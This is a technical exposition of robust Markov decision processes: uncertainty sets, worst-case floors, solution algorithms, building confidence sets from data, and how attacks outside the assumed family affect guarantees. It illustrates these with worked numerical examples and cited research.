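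A planner can stop early and still have a valid floor if rewards are never negative and the values start at zero. The values then never fall from one sweep to the next, and each sweep's values are a floor for the policy that takes the actions that sweep found best. After three sweeps, the floor for careful repairs is 2.32, which is valid but far too low. With other starting values, the final values can exceed the policy's true worst case, though that worst case is still within 2εγ/(1 − γ) of the best floor possible, or 0.18 for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9. Both results require finding the true minimum in step 2, because a solver that stops at a distribution that isn't quite the worst will overstate the floor.

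To evaluate a fixed policy, the planner leaves out the maximum. The adversary then faces an ordinary MDP, where its action in each state is a choice from 𝒫ₛ and its reward is the agent's loss. Evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard for general sets, but here it is a standard planning problem, provided that the planner can solve the minimisation in each state efficiently. Fast methods exist for common sets based on distance from an estimate.

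### When the agent has to randomise

With an (s,a)-rectangular uncertainty set, the adversary can choose the worst case for every action at once, so each action has a fixed worst-case value, whatever probabilities the agent assigns to the actions. Choosing at random gives an average of these values, which can't exceed the largest, so the agent can take the action with the highest worst-case value in each state.

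With an s-rectangular set, the adversary may have to weaken its attack on one action to strengthen its attack on another, so randomising between actions can raise the floor. When the work crew could block only one road, the robot's two routes had floors of 4 and 4.7 on their own, but mixing them gave a floor of 5.26. To back up the value of such a state, the planner has to solve a small zero-sum game instead of comparing the actions' worst-case values.

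Grand-Clément proves that the agent never needs to mix more than k + 1 actions in a state where the adversary has k independent ways to vary the transitions. The optimal probabilities can be irrational, however. He gives an example with two states, two actions and rewards of 0 and 1 where the only optimal probability is √3 − 1, which an algorithm that uses fractions can only approximate.

An s-rectangular set must also be convex to guarantee that a policy based only on the current state is optimal among all policies. Grand-Clément proves that max-min equals min-max if the set is also closed. The minimax theorem applies to the one-step expression in each state, but not directly to the return, which lacks the required shape as a function of the policy and the environment. Both results hold for a closed (s,a)-rectangular set even if it isn't convex.

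### One backup, and its link to regularisation

The minimisation in step 2 is often simple. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Suppose an action leads to a state worth 10 with nominal probability 0.7 and to a state worth 2 with probability 0.3. Leaving out the reward and the discount, its nominal expectation is 7.6. If the set contains every distribution within a distance of 0.1, the adversary does the most damage by moving 0.1 of probability from the better state to the worse one:

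0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8.

The loss of 0.8 is the radius, 0.1, times the spread between the highest and lowest values, 8. If the reward doesn't depend on the next state, putting this into the robust Bellman equation gives

v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × (nominal expectation of v) − γ × radius × spread of v ].

This is an ordinary Bellman equation with no adversary and an added penalty, called a regulariser in machine learning. An action with a larger radius has a larger penalty, so the agent prefers actions whose effects are better known.

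If the radius is the same for every state and action, so is the penalty. The penalty then lowers every value by the same amount and leaves the ranking of actions unchanged, so the robust policy is the same as the nominal policy but its guaranteed return is lower. With a spread of 8, a radius of 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.72 per step, or 7.2 over the whole episode. The machine's robust policy differs from its nominal one only because the two kinds of repair have different radii.

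Uncertain rewards can produce a penalty that depends on the policy. Suppose the adversary can change the rewards of a state's actions by amounts whose squares sum to at most α². The largest reduction it can make in the expected reward is α times the square root of the sum of the squared action probabilities. This is α if the agent always takes the same action and about 0.71α if it splits evenly between two. The penalty favours randomising because the adversary has to divide its budget among the actions.

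The total-variation formula is exact only if the action's nominal probability of reaching the best state is at least as large as the probability the adversary can move. If an action is nominally certain to reach the state worth 2, its worst case is still 2, but the formula gives 1.2, which is lower than the value of any state. The formula's floor is still valid in such cases, but it is too low. A uniform radius can also change the policy, because some actions lose less than the full penalty.

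The spread covers every state that the set lets the adversary use. A plain total-variation ball lets the adversary move probability to the worst state in the problem, even if the action could never lead there. A designer can rule out such jumps by limiting the set to states the action can reach. Each action then has its own spread.

A planner also can't calculate the penalty once and subtract it from the rewards before solving the problem, unless the values are already known. In the machine example, the spread grows from 1 after the first sweep to 1.37 at the end. Other distances lead to other penalties, and if the uncertainty set links different states, there may be no penalty that works state by state. Despite the equivalence, a penalty added to stabilise training implies no floor until someone identifies an uncertainty set that corresponds to it.

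### Fixed and switching adversaries

In the two-button machine with γ = 0.9, an agent that learns from its first press guarantees 4.29 if the wiring stays fixed, while the best policy without memory guarantees 2.37. If the adversary can rewire the machine before every press, no policy can guarantee more than 2.37, even with memory. An adversary that knows the policy and the history can work out which button the agent is more likely to press and make that button the bad one, so the agent expects at most half of each payment.

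Robust value iteration returns 2.37 for this machine even if the wiring is fixed, because each backup takes a new minimum and so ignores what the agent has learned. The set is s-rectangular but not convex, since it contains only the two wirings. Adding all the blends of the two would not change the Bellman equation, but it would let the adversary pick a machine where each button works half the time, which leaves the agent nothing to learn. A designer who is sure that the environment is fixed and is one of a few candidates could therefore do much better than the value computed from the Bellman equation, but may have to solve a much harder problem to find out how. Fixed and switching adversaries give the same robust value for closed, convex s-rectangular sets and for all closed (s,a)-rectangular sets, provided that a switching adversary in the s-rectangular case must act before it sees the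 agent's action.

Grand-Clément distinguishes three kinds of switching adversary by what they see before they choose. If the adversary sees the current state and the agent's action, the planner can replace the family with the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. If the adversary sees only the state, the planner can use the smallest s-rectangular set instead. An adversary that chooses before seeing the current state must still obey any constraints that link states. It can act only on its beliefs about the current state, so its problem resembles a partially observable MDP, a model where the decision maker doesn't see the state directly.

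Switching can help even this last kind of adversary. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an agent with no choices moves between states A and B and earns 1 whenever it stays put. From either state, the next state is A with probability λ, and the adversary picks λ. Suppose the agent starts in A and γ is 0.9. If λ is fixed, the agent earns at least 4.99. If the adversary can alternate between λ = 0 and λ = 1, the agent has to move at every step and earns nothing. The set is convex, but it isn't rectangular because both states share λ.

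### What it costs to separate the states

When a family ties states together, a designer can always replace it with a rectangular set that contains it. Any floor over the larger set is also a floor over the original family, because a minimum over more environments can't be higher, but it may be much lower. If the adversary can pick a separate λ for A and B, it can force a move from both, and the floor falls from 4.99 to 0 even if the adversary has to fix its choices in advance.

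Separating the states can also lead the planner to a worse policy. In the earlier example with two starting states, the reward was 1 − p in state A and 2p − 1 for gambling in state B, with the same p in both. With an even chance of starting in either state, the agent could guarantee an average return of ¼ by gambling half the time in B. If the planner allows a different p in each state, the worst case is p = 1 in A and p = 0 in B, so it never gambles and computes a floor of 0. This policy's floor is also 0 when both states share the same p, because at p = 1 the reward without gambling is 0 in both states. The planner has therefore given up a guarantee of ¼.

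One might hope to avoid this cost by finding a Bellman equation that works for coupled sets. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang show that no set that couples states in an essential way is compatible with such an equation for every possible reward function. A Bellman backup finds the worst transitions separately in each state. The results describe a real member of the family only if one environment is the worst in all the states at once. Grand-Clément and colleagues call this simultaneous solvability, and requiring it for all rewards amounts to requiring rectangularity. (The exact condition is on the set together with all its blends, so a non-rectangular set can still qualify if the environments it lacks are blends of others.)

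Some coupled sets do work if the rewards are restricted. In a factor-based set, also called r-rectangular, the transitions out of every state and action are mixtures of the same few distributions:

P(s, a, s′) = Σ uₛₐ(i) wᵢ(s′).

The weights uₛₐ(i) are known, and the adversary picks each factor wᵢ from its own set. A factor might represent a disease process that affects many groups of patients to different degrees. Since changing one factor changes the transitions in many states, the resulting set of transition models isn't rectangular in general.

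If the reward depends only on the current state and action, this coupling does not weaken the adversary. The worst version of a factor is the one that gives the lowest expected next-state value, and it is the same for every state and action. One choice of factors is therefore the worst everywhere, and the ordinary robust Bellman equation gives the exact floor. Replacing the set with the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it doesn't lower the floor, and the best policy needs neither memory nor randomness.

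Researchers introduced non-rectangular sets to make robust planning less conservative, and Grand-Clément and colleagues argue that this result undermines the practical case for factor-based sets. But the result concerns only the smallest rectangular set around the factor-based one. Factors can still be useful because they can describe what a designer knows more accurately than separate ranges for every state and action, and a rectangular set drawn up without them may be much larger.

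The argument fails if rewards depend on the next state, as the robot's do when it earns 10 for getting through and −20 for failing. In an ordinary MDP, these rewards can be replaced by their average for each state and action, but here the average depends on the transitions that the adversary chooses. A version of a factor that is bad for one action may then be good for another. Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, two actions and a single factor. At γ = 0.9, the best policy without memory has a floor of −3.33, while a policy that adjusts after seeing one transition has a floor of −2.66.

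With such rewards, evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard even when there is only one factor. Grand-Clément's proof starts from the problem of finding the largest group of people in a network who all know one another. The adversary picks a distribution over people, and the process draws a person from it at every step. The agent earns 1 unless two people drawn in a row are different and know each other. The adversary does best by spreading the probability evenly over the largest such group. With γ = ½, the worst-case return is 1 divided by the size of that group, so computing the return also solves the network problem.

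A planner can sometimes handle coupling by adding information to the state. Suppose the adversary can depart from the nominal model at most k times in an episode, and the agent sees each departure. The planner can then add the number of remaining departures to the state and solve the larger problem backwards from the end. This is practical when k is small, but a constraint that depends on the details of many earlier choices can make the state far too large for this method.

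### Faster algorithms

Value iteration always converges for rectangular problems, but it can be slow when γ is close to 1. Linear programming, a standard alternative for ordinary MDPs, is less useful here. Grand-Clément's exact linear program for (s,a)-rectangular sets with linear constraints has separate variables for every deterministic policy, and a problem with 50 states and two actions has about 10¹⁵ such policies.

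Policy iteration, another standard method, computes the value of the current policy, improves the policy in every state, and repeats. Computing the value means solving one system of linear equations in an ordinary MDP, but solving the adversary's whole MDP each time in a robust one. The same applies to Markov games (also called stochastic games), where policy iteration with this full evaluation is called the Hoffman–Karp algorithm. Badger and colleagues note that this algorithm can be slower in practice than value iteration.

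In 1969, Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proposed the shortcut of keeping the adversary's strategy fixed during the evaluation. Each round then requires only solving a system of linear equations, but the method can loop forever. This can happen because one player's improvement lowers the other's result, so the values can go up and down without settling. In an ordinary MDP, every improvement raises the values, so the algorithm can't return to an earlier policy.

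Filar and Tolwinski published a modified version in 1991 that takes smaller steps when a full step doesn't reduce the error enough, along with a proof that it converges. Badger and colleagues show that the proof is wrong and count it among several incorrect convergence proofs in this literature. Even in small games, the algorithm can loop forever, and it can stop at a policy arbitrarily far from optimal.

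Their replacement, Residual Conditioned Policy Iteration, keeps the fast steps and adds a correction that adapts to the algorithm's progress. They prove that it converges and that its worst-case running time matches that of value iteration. In their own tests on a wide range of problems, it was several orders of magnitude faster than other algorithms with a convergence guarantee. It requires a complete model of the transitions, so it suits planning rather than learning by trial and error.

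A planner can also check the output of an algorithm that isn't guaranteed to converge. The residual of a list of values is the largest change that one more exact backup would make to it. Badger and colleagues prove for Markov games that if both players use the strategies from that backup, neither can gain more than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the residual by changing only its own strategy. With γ = 0.9 and a residual of 0.001, the most either could gain is 0.018. One extra backup also reveals when a run is stuck in a loop far from the solution, because the residual is then large.

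## How is the perturbation family chosen, and does it contain the real environment?

A floor over a set 𝒫 is useful only if the real environment is in 𝒫, or is at least no worse for the agent than something in it. Nobody can check this directly, because the real transition probabilities P* are unknown. A designer can build the set from data with a method that rarely leaves P* out, or can argue from knowledge of the machine and the site that P* must lie within certain limits. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) sorts these sets into those defined by ranges for the parameters, by limits on moments such as the mean, and by distance from a reference distribution. Most of the statistical results concern sets defined by distance.

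### The confidence guarantee

Suppose a designer uses data to build a set 𝒫̂, with a method whose sets contain P* with probability at least 1 − β. The designer then finds a policy π̂ and its worst-case return W(π̂) over 𝒫̂. The guarantee is

Pr[ R(π̂, P*) ≥ W(π̂) ] ≥ 1 − β.

W(π̂) is the minimum of R(π̂, P) over all P in 𝒫̂, so if P* is in 𝒫̂, R(π̂, P*) is at least W(π̂). Since P* is in 𝒫̂ with probability at least 1 − β, the inequality holds with at least that probability. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2025) states the result in this form, and *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces* (Ramani, 2026) proves a version for continuous states.

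When P* is in the set, the inequality holds for every policy at once, so it holds for π̂ even though the designer chose π̂ with the same data. Ordinary planning lacks this protection, because a planner who picks the policy with the highest estimated return tends to pick one whose return the data overstate, an effect that Ou and Bi call the optimizer's curse. Ramani constructs an MDP where a plan made on the raw estimate achieves at least its estimated return exactly half the time for every odd sample size, and at most three quarters of the time for even ones. More data makes the shortfall in this MDP smaller but not less frequent.

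The probability 1 − β is over random draws of the dataset. With β = 0.05, up to one dataset in twenty produces a set that doesn't contain P*, and the designer can't tell from the data whether this has happened.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof needs a method that captures P* with the stated probability, and that requires several things of the data.

Ramani assumes that there is a single fixed P* and that the draws from it are independent. If the delivery robot's failures come in runs because a work crew stays on the road for a week, 1,000 deliveries over ten weeks carry much less information than 1,000 independent ones.

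The samples must also be typical of the situations where the agent will act. If dispatchers sent the robot by the short route only on quiet days, and did not record why, the failure rate in the log is too low for that route. Collecting more data in the same way narrows the set around that incorrect rate.

The state must include everything that affects the next transition. If a robot's log leaves out the battery charge, the transition frequencies in it are averages over full and low batteries. A new policy that runs the battery down will face different probabilities, even though the robot and the roads haven't changed.

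Finally, the agent has to operate under the same conditions that produced the data. Ramani bounds the loss from deploying a policy where the disturbances follow a different distribution from the one that generated the samples. One part of the bound vanishes as the number of samples grows and the radius shrinks. The other part depends on the mismatch between the two distributions, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

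The usual bounds apply when the number of samples is fixed in advance. A designer who keeps collecting data until the floor looks high enough has in effect tried several sets, and must divide β among them.

### From samples to a radius

The L1 distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, which is twice the total-variation distance. Schnitzer and colleagues use a standard bound by Weissman and others. If a state-action pair has a possible successors and n samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its true distribution lies within

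ε = √( 2[ln(2ᵃ − 2) − ln δ] / n )

of the observed frequencies in L1 distance.

Take 50 state-action pairs with 5 possible successors and 1,000 samples each. All 50 sets have to contain their true distributions at once. The chance that at least one of them fails to do so is at most the sum of the separate chances (the union bound), so for 95% joint confidence the designer sets δ = 0.05/50 = 0.001. This gives

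ε = √( 2(3.40 + 6.91) / 1000 ) ≈ 0.144,

or 0.072 in total variation.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.99% increases the L1 radius only from 0.144 to 0.182. Halving the radius, however, takes four times the data. With 1,000 possible successors instead of 5, a radius of 0.144 takes about 68,000 samples per state-action pair. Petrik and Russell (2019) point out in *Beyond Confidence Regions* that if every state is a possible successor, the dataset has to grow roughly with the square of the number of states.

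### A process that has never failed

Consider a process that pays 1 per step until it fails and nothing afterwards. If it fails with probability η per step, its expected return v satisfies v = 1 + γ(1 − η)v, because it earns 1 now and is still running at the next step with probability 1 − η. So

v = 1/(1 − γ(1 − η)).

Suppose γ is 0.99 and none of the samples contains a failure. A planner who trusts the frequencies sets η to 0 and computes a return of 100. But under the L1 set, the adversary can move 0.072 of probability to failure, which lowers the return to about 12.3.

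Small errors matter here because they recur at every step. With γ = 0.99, the return covers roughly the next hundred steps, so even a per-step failure probability of 0.01 halves it. Still, a worst-case return of 12.3 is far more pessimistic than the data justify. If η were 0.072, the chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 samples would be less than one in 10³². The L1 radius is wide because the bound must hold for every distribution, including those close to 50–50, where frequencies fluctuate most.

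Schnitzer and colleagues also use exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) intervals, one for each transition probability. This example has 250 transition probabilities, so each interval has an error probability of 0.0002, split equally between its two ends. With no failures in n samples, the upper limit on η is 1 − 0.0001^(1/n). For 1,000 samples the limit is 0.0092, and the floor rises to 52.4 with the same data and joint confidence.

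| Samples per pair, no failures | Floor from L1 bound | Floor from exact intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.3 | 10.3 |
| 1,000 | 12.3 | 52.4 |
| 10,000 | 30.8 | 91.6 |
| 100,000 | 58.5 | 99.1 |

Reaching a floor of 90 takes about 8,200 samples per pair with exact intervals and about 4.1 million with the L1 bound. A low floor can therefore result from a dangerous process, too little data, or just a loose bound. An operator who sees a floor of 12.3 should try a tighter bound before rejecting the policy or collecting more data.

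### The choice of distance

Other distances can instead exclude too much. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a common measure of how one distribution differs from another, is infinite if the first gives positive probability to an outcome that the second rules out. The same is true of the χ² distance. As Ramani defines them, a KL or χ² set around the observed frequencies therefore excludes any model that allows an outcome missing from the data, whatever the radius. In the survival example, the floor would be 100 after ten samples as well as after 1,000. (Measuring the divergence the other way round, from the frequencies to the candidate model, avoids this.) To shrink the L1 sets in their experiments, Petrik and Russell likewise treat transitions that never appear in the data as impossible. That is reasonable when most transitions are impossible, but it leaves the agent unprotected against a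 rare failure that it has not yet seen.

Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far. A Wasserstein set can include outcomes that nobody has observed, and it allows more probability to move to outcomes near the observed ones than to remote ones. This suits continuous quantities such as wind speed or demand. For a failure, the designer has to decide how far "failed" is from "running", and the floor depends on that choice because, at ten times the distance, the same radius allows a tenth of the failure probability.

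The radius of a Wasserstein set shrinks slowly with more data when the uncertain quantity has many dimensions. In Ramani's results, the radius is proportional to N^(−1/m) for large N, where N is the number of samples and m ≥ 3 is the number of dimensions. Halving the radius therefore takes 8 times the data in three dimensions and 1,024 times in ten. The formula also contains constants that depend on the tails of the unknown distribution, so the designer must make assumptions about extreme events before computing the radius.

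The set also does not have to be centred on the observed frequencies. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) uses predictive models to choose both the centre and the radius, and notes that the usual argument holds as long as the resulting set contains the unknown distribution with the stated probability. This helps if a model trained on related cases predicts better than a short local record, but someone then has to test how often the model's sets contain the true distribution.

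### Bayesian sets and floors without containment

A Bayesian designer starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and updates it with the data to get a posterior. Petrik and Russell first build Bayesian credible sets. For each state-action pair, they take the smallest L1 ball around the posterior mean such that the posterior probability of the true transition distribution lying outside the ball is below δ divided by the number of pairs, where δ is now the total allowed error. The resulting guarantee is conditional on the data and depends on the quality of the prior.

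Their main proposal drops the requirement that the set contain P*. Let v̂ be the list of worst-case values computed for the chosen policy. For the floor to hold, it is enough that, in every state,

min over p in 𝒫ₛₐ of Σ p(s′)v̂(s′) ≤ Σ P*(s, a, s′)v̂(s′),

where a is the policy's action. One backup with the true probabilities then gives values at least as high as v̂. Further backups can only raise them, and they converge to the policy's true values. A confidence region guarantees this inequality for every possible v̂ and every policy at once, which is more than a floor for one policy needs.

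Because v̂ and the set depend on each other, Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, starts with a guess at v̂, builds a small set that is safe for it, and solves the robust MDP. If the set isn't safe for the resulting values, RSVF builds one that is safe for them and all earlier values, then repeats the process. It may never finish, in which case the designer can fall back on the credible sets.

The survival example shows how small such a set can be. Suppose the prior is uniform over all distributions on the five successors. After 1,000 samples without a failure, the posterior probability that η exceeds x is (1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁴, which is 0.001 at x ≈ 0.0069. The set can then consist of a single distribution with that failure probability. This distribution is almost certainly not the true one, but the floor it gives, 59.6, holds with 95% posterior probability across all 50 pairs. The set works only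 for this policy and these values, so the designer has to rebuild it if the rewards change.

The floor can also depend too heavily on the prior. A prior equivalent to having already seen 100,000 safe steps raises the floor to 99.3 with the same 1,000 samples. That is reasonable if those earlier steps took place on comparable machines, but otherwise the floor mostly reflects the designer's opinion.

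Petrik and Russel tested the methods at 95% confidence on simulated datasets. For a single transition to five states with known values, the floor should fail about 5% of the time. It failed 0% of the time with the L1 and credible sets and 5% with RSVF. On two full MDPs, the standard test problem RiverSwim and a model of population control, no robust method's floor failed, so even RSVF was too cautious. In an earlier version of the work, *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (2018), Russel and Petrik reported bounds almost twice as tight as those from credible sets on an invasive-species problem, again with no failures. They attribute the remaining caution to the union bound, the approximate construction of the sets and rectangularity.

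### Using known structure

Designers can also learn more from the data if they know that parts of a system behave independently. Schnitzer and colleagues give the example of a network of machines in which each machine's probability of failing depends only on its own condition and that of its neighbours. A model with this structure is called a factored MDP.

Consider a ring of ten machines, each either working or failed, ignoring the administrator's actions. A flat model has 1,024 states, each with up to 1,024 successors. If about a million observed transitions are spread evenly, each state has 1,000 samples, and the L1 radius at 95% confidence is 1.2 out of a maximum of 2. The factored model needs only 80 two-outcome distributions, because each machine has one for each of the eight possible joint conditions of itself and its two neighbours. Every transition provides a sample for all ten machines,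 so each distribution gets about 128,000 samples and has a radius of 0.011. Schnitzer and colleagues prove that the radii of the parts can be added, which gives 0.11 for the whole system.

Their experiments show savings in data on larger problems. In an aircraft collision-avoidance problem at 99.99% confidence, flat learning took a million simulated trajectories to reach a certain floor. Adding L1 radii reduced this to 300,000, and using exact intervals and a tighter way of combining the parts reduced it to 60,000.

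All this depends on the independence assumption being true. If two machines each fail with probability 0.01 and their failures are independent, the probability of both failing together is 0.0001. If they share a power supply, it can be as high as 0.01. The data on each machine separately would look the same in both cases, so with a shared power supply the factored set would shrink around the wrong joint distribution.

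### Margins from engineering knowledge

A designer sometimes knows the limits of a physical quantity better than any dataset could show, but this knowledge can be hard to express as a distance. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) gives the example of a warehouse whose designer knows how far the real demand rate may differ from the simulated one. It is unclear what KL radius this corresponds to, and a KL ball would also include demand patterns of quite different shapes. The paper instead builds the set from mixtures of several candidate models, such as models of demand. If the candidates are similar, the set is small and the policy is only slightly cautious. The set's coverage depends on which candidates are listed, and there is no confidence level that the list is complete.

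Engineering margins and statistical margins can also be combined. Suppose a simulator's failure probability is 0.001 per step but the real one is 0.01. With unlimited simulated data and no other margin, the floor in the survival example approaches 91, while the real return is 50.3. An engineer who knows that the two probabilities differ by at most 0.01 can add that to the radius. By the triangle inequality, a set of radius ε + 0.01 in total variation contains the real distribution whenever the simulated one is within ε of the estimate. In the case with 1,000 samples and no failures, this lowers the exact-interval floor from 52.4 to 34.5. More data would raise it again, but never above 50.3, because no amount of simulation removes the engineer's 0.01. (KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so KL radii don't add up this way.)

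### How much data does robust learning need?

Much of the recent theory takes the radius as given. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a learner that has samples from a nominal model and wants the policy with the best worst-case return over a prescribed set around that model. The sample complexity is the number of samples needed to find a policy whose worst-case return is within ε of that best value. The results usually assume a simulator that can produce a next state for any state and action.

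*Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) gives new bounds for KL sets and collects earlier ones for other distances. The table shows these bounds for γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 1, which is 1% of the largest possible return. For KL, the smallest positive transition probability in the nominal model is set to 0.01. The table omits constants and logarithms, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

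| Set | Radius | Samples per state-action pair |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary learning) | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Total variation | 0.1 | 100,000 |
| χ² | 0.1 | 33,000,000 |
| KL | 0.1 | 64,000,000 |
| KL | 4.6 or more | 100 |

The best earlier bound for KL gives 10 billion samples in the fourth row. The radii are on different scales, so the rows can't be used to rank the distances.

Robust learning with a total-variation set takes less data than ordinary learning, and the survival formula helps to explain why. If an adversary can send the agent to the worst state with probability 0.1 at every step, the values of the best and worst states differ by at most 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9), or about 9.2. In an ordinary MDP the gap can be close to 100. When the gap is smaller, a given error in the transition probabilities causes a smaller error in the estimated values.

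The last row has a similar explanation. A KL radius of ln(1/0.01) ≈ 4.6 lets the adversary pick any successor possible under the nominal model and make it certain. The learner then only has to find out which successors are possible, and observing one that has probability 0.01 takes about a hundred samples, up to a logarithmic factor.

These results show how quickly a learner can approach the best floor for a given set, but not whether that set contains the deployed environment. Ramani stresses that using data to choose a radius that covers P* is a different problem.

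### Opponents who react

A confidence level from past data does not cover an opponent who changes behaviour after seeing the new policy. Suppose a robot has made 1,000 trips by the long route, at irregular times, without a theft. The exact interval above puts the theft probability at no more than 0.0092 per trip. A robust planner then sends the robot that way every morning at nine. A thief who notices can wait for it, and so can make the theft probability almost any value. The interval is valid only if later trips come from the same distribution as the first 1,000, and those trips reflect how people behaved before this policy existed.

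The adversary in the robust MDP knows the policy, so the floor covers a reacting opponent if every possible reaction lies inside the set. But past data cannot establish that. Let P(π) denote the transition probabilities after the opponent has adapted to π. The statistics show that the old P(π₀) is probably in 𝒫̂, but the floor requires P(π̂) to be in 𝒫̂.

Data can help if the response to a new decision resembles the responses to similar decisions in the past. *Decision-Dependent Distributionally Robust Optimization with Application to Dynamic Pricing* (2025) studies settings where the distribution depends on the decision, as demand depends on price. It constructs sets of distributions that contain the true distribution for every possible decision at once, with a stated confidence. The radius of these sets includes a term for the largest distance between a possible decision and the nearest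 one already tried. If a shop has tried only prices of 10, 20 and 30, more sales data at those prices won't reduce that term.

Customers may react to a price of 15 roughly as they did to 10 and 20. But a thief or an attacker looks for the one change in the policy that creates an opening, and can respond to it abruptly. A designer facing such an opponent has to base the perturbation set on what the opponent can do, such as how many roads one crew can block.

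## What is left of the guarantee against an attack nobody specified?

A floor over a family 𝒫 applies only to the environments in 𝒫. In any other environment, the return may be above the floor or far below it. The delivery robot that always takes the long route has a floor of 4.7 if that route fails at most 5% of the time. If the long route fails half the time, the expected return is −7. If the short route fails every time, which the family also excludes, the robot still gets at least 4.7 because it never takes that route.

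The floor therefore holds under some attacks that nobody planned for. But the operator can't tell which ones without calculating the policy's return under each, which requires a description of the attack.

### No floor without an assumption

Putting every possible environment in the family to cover unspecified attacks can make the guaranteed return very low. Suppose that rewards depend only on the current state and action and lie between 0 and 1, and that in some state every action gives a reward of 0. An adversary that may choose any transition can send the agent to that state after its first step and keep it there, so the agent gets only its first reward. With γ = 0.99, the highest conceivable return is 100, but no policy has a worst-case return above 1.

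More generally, take the best reward available in each state, and let m be the lowest of these. The robust value is then

v(s) = max over a of r(s, a) + γm/(1 − γ).

Only the first term depends on what the agent does, so the robust policy takes the highest immediate reward and ignores the future. This usually works badly in the environments the agent is likely to meet. For the delivery robot, both routes have a worst-case return of −20, so the robust objective does not favor either.

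The survival example, a process that pays 1 per step until it fails, shows what happens between the two extremes. Here γ is 0.99.

| Largest failure probability allowed per step | Floor |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 91.0 |
| 0.01 | 50.3 |
| 0.1 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 1 |

Anyone who claims a floor of 90 for this process is assuming that the failure probability is at most about 0.11% per step. In any problem, a designer who claims a floor above the lowest possible return has excluded every environment where the policy would do worse than that floor. How far the floor can be trusted depends on the reasons for excluding those environments.

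Sometimes the designer can base the guarantee on a safer assumption. If the robot may stay in its depot and earn 0, it can guarantee a return of 0 whatever happens on the roads. This guarantee needs no limit on the failure probabilities, but it assumes that nobody can attack the depot.

### When the real environment is just outside the family

If the real environment is close to the family, the return can't fall arbitrarily far below the floor. Let Q be the real transition probabilities, and suppose some P in 𝒫 is within total-variation distance δ of Q for every state and action. Assume the policy π depends only on the current state, and rewards depend only on the current state and action. Let V(s) be the expected return of π from state s under P, and D the difference between the highest and lowest values of V.

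Now imagine an environment that follows Q for the first k transitions and P from then on. With k = 0 this is simply P, and as k grows it approaches Q. Raising k by one changes a single transition. Everything after that transition still follows P, so the change affects the return only through the average of V at the next state. Moving δ of probability changes that average by at most δD, and discounting multiplies the effect by γᵏ⁺¹. Adding up the changes for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives

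γδD(1 + γ + γ² + …) = γδD/(1 − γ),

and therefore

R(π, Q) ≥ W(π) − γδD/(1 − γ).

Researchers call such results simulation lemmas because they also bound how far a return measured in a simulator can be from the real return.

In the survival example, a family that allows a failure probability of up to 0.01 gives a floor of 50.3. If the real probability is 0.02, δ is 0.01 and the real return is 33.6. A designer who knows only that returns lie between 0 and 100 has to set D to 100, and the bound then permits a loss of 99, which is more than the floor. Using the actual difference of 50.3 between the returns of a running process and a failed one reduces the permitted loss to 49.7, which leaves a guaranteed return of only 0.5.

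The bound is this loose because it counts the mismatch at every future step, even though a process that has failed can't fail again. At the real failure probability, the process runs for a discounted total of 33.6 steps, not the 1/(1 − γ) = 100 used in the bound. Substituting 33.6 gives 0.99 × 0.01 × 50.3 × 33.6 ≈ 16.7, which equals the real loss. But the designer can't use that figure without knowing the real failure probability.

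The lemma is much more useful for the machine that can break down and be repaired. With careful repairs, γ = 0.9 and a breakdown probability of at most 0.2, the floor was 7.53 for a running machine and a broken one was worth 6.16, so D is only 1.37. If breakdowns happen with probability 0.25, the lemma limits the loss to 0.62 and so guarantees a return of about 6.9, while the real return is 7.1.

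The lemma helps when the agent can recover from bad transitions, since D is then small, or when δ is much smaller than 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99 and D = 100, δ must be below about 0.0001 to keep the loss under 1.

A designer who knows δ can usually get a higher floor by adding it to the family as an engineering margin. In the survival example, this raises the floor from 0.5 to 33.6. But both approaches require a value for δ, which nobody has for an unspecified attack.

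### How an attack can fall outside the family

The simulation lemma deals with attacks that are like the ones in the family but larger. An attack can also reach the agent through another channel, coordinate its effects over time, use information the designer assumed the attacker lacked, or have a different aim.

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) formalizes the channels. At each step, the attacker can change the environment's state, then the agent's observation, then the action it sends, and finally the reward it receives. Each manipulation must come from a feasible set, such as the false observations that look similar to the true one.

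Against a fixed policy, the attacker's problem is an MDP with four moves per step, so standard planning methods can find the best attack. If the number of possible rewards is finite, this takes time polynomial in the size of the environment and the policy. An attacker who knows neither the environment nor the policy can learn the best attack by ordinary reinforcement learning if it can watch and manipulate the interaction.

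McMahan and colleagues illustrate this on a 10 × 10 grid where an agent has 20 steps. It earns 1 for reaching the opposite corner and 1 for each further step it stays there, and it loses 20 whenever it enters a lava cell. The attacker can act only in two unmonitored regions. The table shows the return of the policy that is optimal without an attack.

| Attack | Return |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| Moving the agent (state) | 0 |
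| Falsifying its position (observation) | −100 |
| Replacing its action | −160 |

The attack that looks most powerful, moving the agent, did the least damage because an agent placed in lava walks straight out. When the designers take the attacks into account, the best policy goes between the two unmonitored regions and still earns 3, but that floor depends on knowing where the regions end.

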